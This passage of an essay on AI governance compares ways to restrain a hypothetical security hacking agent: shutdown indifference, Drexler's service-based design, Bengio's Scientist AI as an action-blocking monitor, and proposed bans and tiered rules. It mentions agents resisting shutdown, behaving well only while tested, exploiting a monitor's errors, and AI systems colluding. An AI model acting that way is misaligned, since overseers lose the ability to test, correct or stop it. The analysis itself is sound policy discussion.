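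Never spending resources to keep itself running would be a problem for the security agent, since attackers will try to switch it off. The agent would put no effort into defending its own server for that purpose, so the company would have to protect the server some other way.

Thorstad would prefer to establish how likely agents are to resist shutdown before anyone accepts these losses. That makes sense for a remedy with large drawbacks, but the evidence may never be conclusive. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to responsibly run realistic experiments on the most dangerous behaviours.

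### Services and predictors in place of agents

The designs so far all start with an agent and restrain it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) questions whether people need one powerful agent at all. He describes a future in which AI reaches superhuman ability through many services that each do particular tasks, including developing new services. Agents could exist, but only as one product among many. Translation is one of his examples of a service that could be both superhuman and safe.

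The company could divide its security work in the same way. One system would look for flaws in the code, another would write repairs, a third would test them, and a technician would decide what to install. Each system would finish its job and stop, and none would have the objective of keeping the company secure. This makes it less likely that any one system has both an open-ended objective and the skill to protect it, though there is no mathematical guarantee. It also takes the technician's time and slows the work somewhat.

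In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a different non-agentic system called Scientist AI. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty as probabilities, and neither would have goals or take actions. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

One proposed use of Scientist AI is to check other agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and block it if the chance was too high. The threshold would be hard to choose for a hacking agent, because most of what an expert does in a legitimate security test would be harmful elsewhere, and a strict threshold could block useful work too. Scientist AI would need information about who owns each computer and what the owner has agreed to. Its estimates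 would also have to stay reliable against an agent that might learn to exploit its mistakes.

The obvious objection to both proposals is that users will join the parts into agents. Someone with an excellent predictor can ask which command is most likely to get into a server, run it, report the result, and ask again. That loop is an agent even if the predictor has no goals of its own, and many current agents work much like this.

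Drexler replies that agents with general abilities would add little to what a good set of services already provides. He also thinks competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that by the time somebody could build a dangerous agent, other people would already have services of comparable ability to defend themselves with. But he lists among the risks that services could help people build dangerous agents, and says researchers still need to study how to keep a group of services from behaving like an agent.

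The reply is more convincing for the top levels of a company than for its computer network. In September 2026, OpenAI's researchers still set their own priorities, as Drexler would expect, but they had delegated much of the work below that level. A company saves time by letting a system that finds flaws send its results directly to one that repairs them. It can connect the two in an afternoon and remove the technician from the process by changing one more setting.

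Separate systems can also join up without anyone connecting them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Those agents were mostly copies of one model working on similar problems. Drexler's argument that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt may hold better for systems with different designs and tasks. The service approach therefore needs real barriers between its parts, and people have to maintain them even when the work would go faster without them.

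### Rules for kinds of system

If anyone can turn a safe component into an agent, a safe design protects people only when its users keep to it, which is one reason to consider laws. In April 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues proposed in the journal *Science* that governments should stop developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They meant systems designed to prefer one plan over another when it is expected to serve a goal better over a long period.

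They argued that safety tests can't settle whether such an agent is safe. A capable agent might recognise a test and behave well until it ended, and giving the agent a realistic chance to misbehave could itself be dangerous. Since nobody can measure a system's abilities before it exists, regulators would estimate how much computing power and other resources a developer would need to reach dangerous capabilities.

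This rule doesn't require general capability, so it could cover a narrow expert. It would clearly cover an agent trained to keep a company's intrusions low over many years. Whether it covers the security agent is less clear, because the developers may have trained that agent only on tasks that last hours or days. Its long-term objective came later, from a customer's four-word instruction, so a regulator who looked only at the training would miss it.

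In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes the strictest rules for these systems and lighter ones for systems with only one or two of the three properties, such as AlphaFold, which is extremely good at its task but has little autonomy or generality.

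The security agent clearly has autonomy and, at least in hacking, intelligence. Whether it is general depends on the definition. The strictest rules don't apply to it if "general" means matching experts at most kinds of work. A definition that only requires being able to attempt almost anything would cover the agent, but also many ordinary office assistants that have some autonomy and are very good at a few things.

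The table applies the two proposals to four systems.

| System | Ban on capable long-term planning agents | Strictest rules for autonomy, generality and intelligence combined |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Not covered, because it doesn't pursue long-term plans | Not covered, because it is narrow and has little autonomy |
| Expert hacking agent doing a two-week audit | Probably not covered | Covered if "general" means able to attempt most tasks |
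| The same agent, told to keep a company secure | Covered if instructions count as well as training | Covered if "general" means able to attempt most tasks |
| A program that plans a forest's harvests over 50 years | Could be covered if it used enough computing power | Not covered, because it is narrow |

Cohen and colleagues' rule could distinguish between the two hacking jobs, but only based on their instructions. It might also forbid a harmless forest planner if regulators used computing power to measure danger. Aguirre's combination allows the forest planner but treats both hacking jobs alike, because none of his three properties describes the objective.

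In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. A list like this can cover a narrow system that has one dangerous trait but is mediocre at everything else. It can also cover too much. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the Act would criminalise today's AI.

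The wording of a ban matters a great deal for hacking, because companies need the same skill to find and repair their own flaws. A ban on systems that can break into well-defended networks would cover both the security agent and the agent doing a two-week audit. Banning systems that resist being switched off would still allow the audit, but regulators might not discover that a system had this trait until someone tried to stop it.

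A rule about how people use agents could separate the two jobs more directly. For example, it could require every agent above a certain level of hacking skill to have an end date, a list of permitted targets, and a shut-off it cannot control. The rule would not affect AlphaFold or the forest planner. But it would be much harder to enforce than a ban on building certain systems, because anyone who has the model can give it a longer job.
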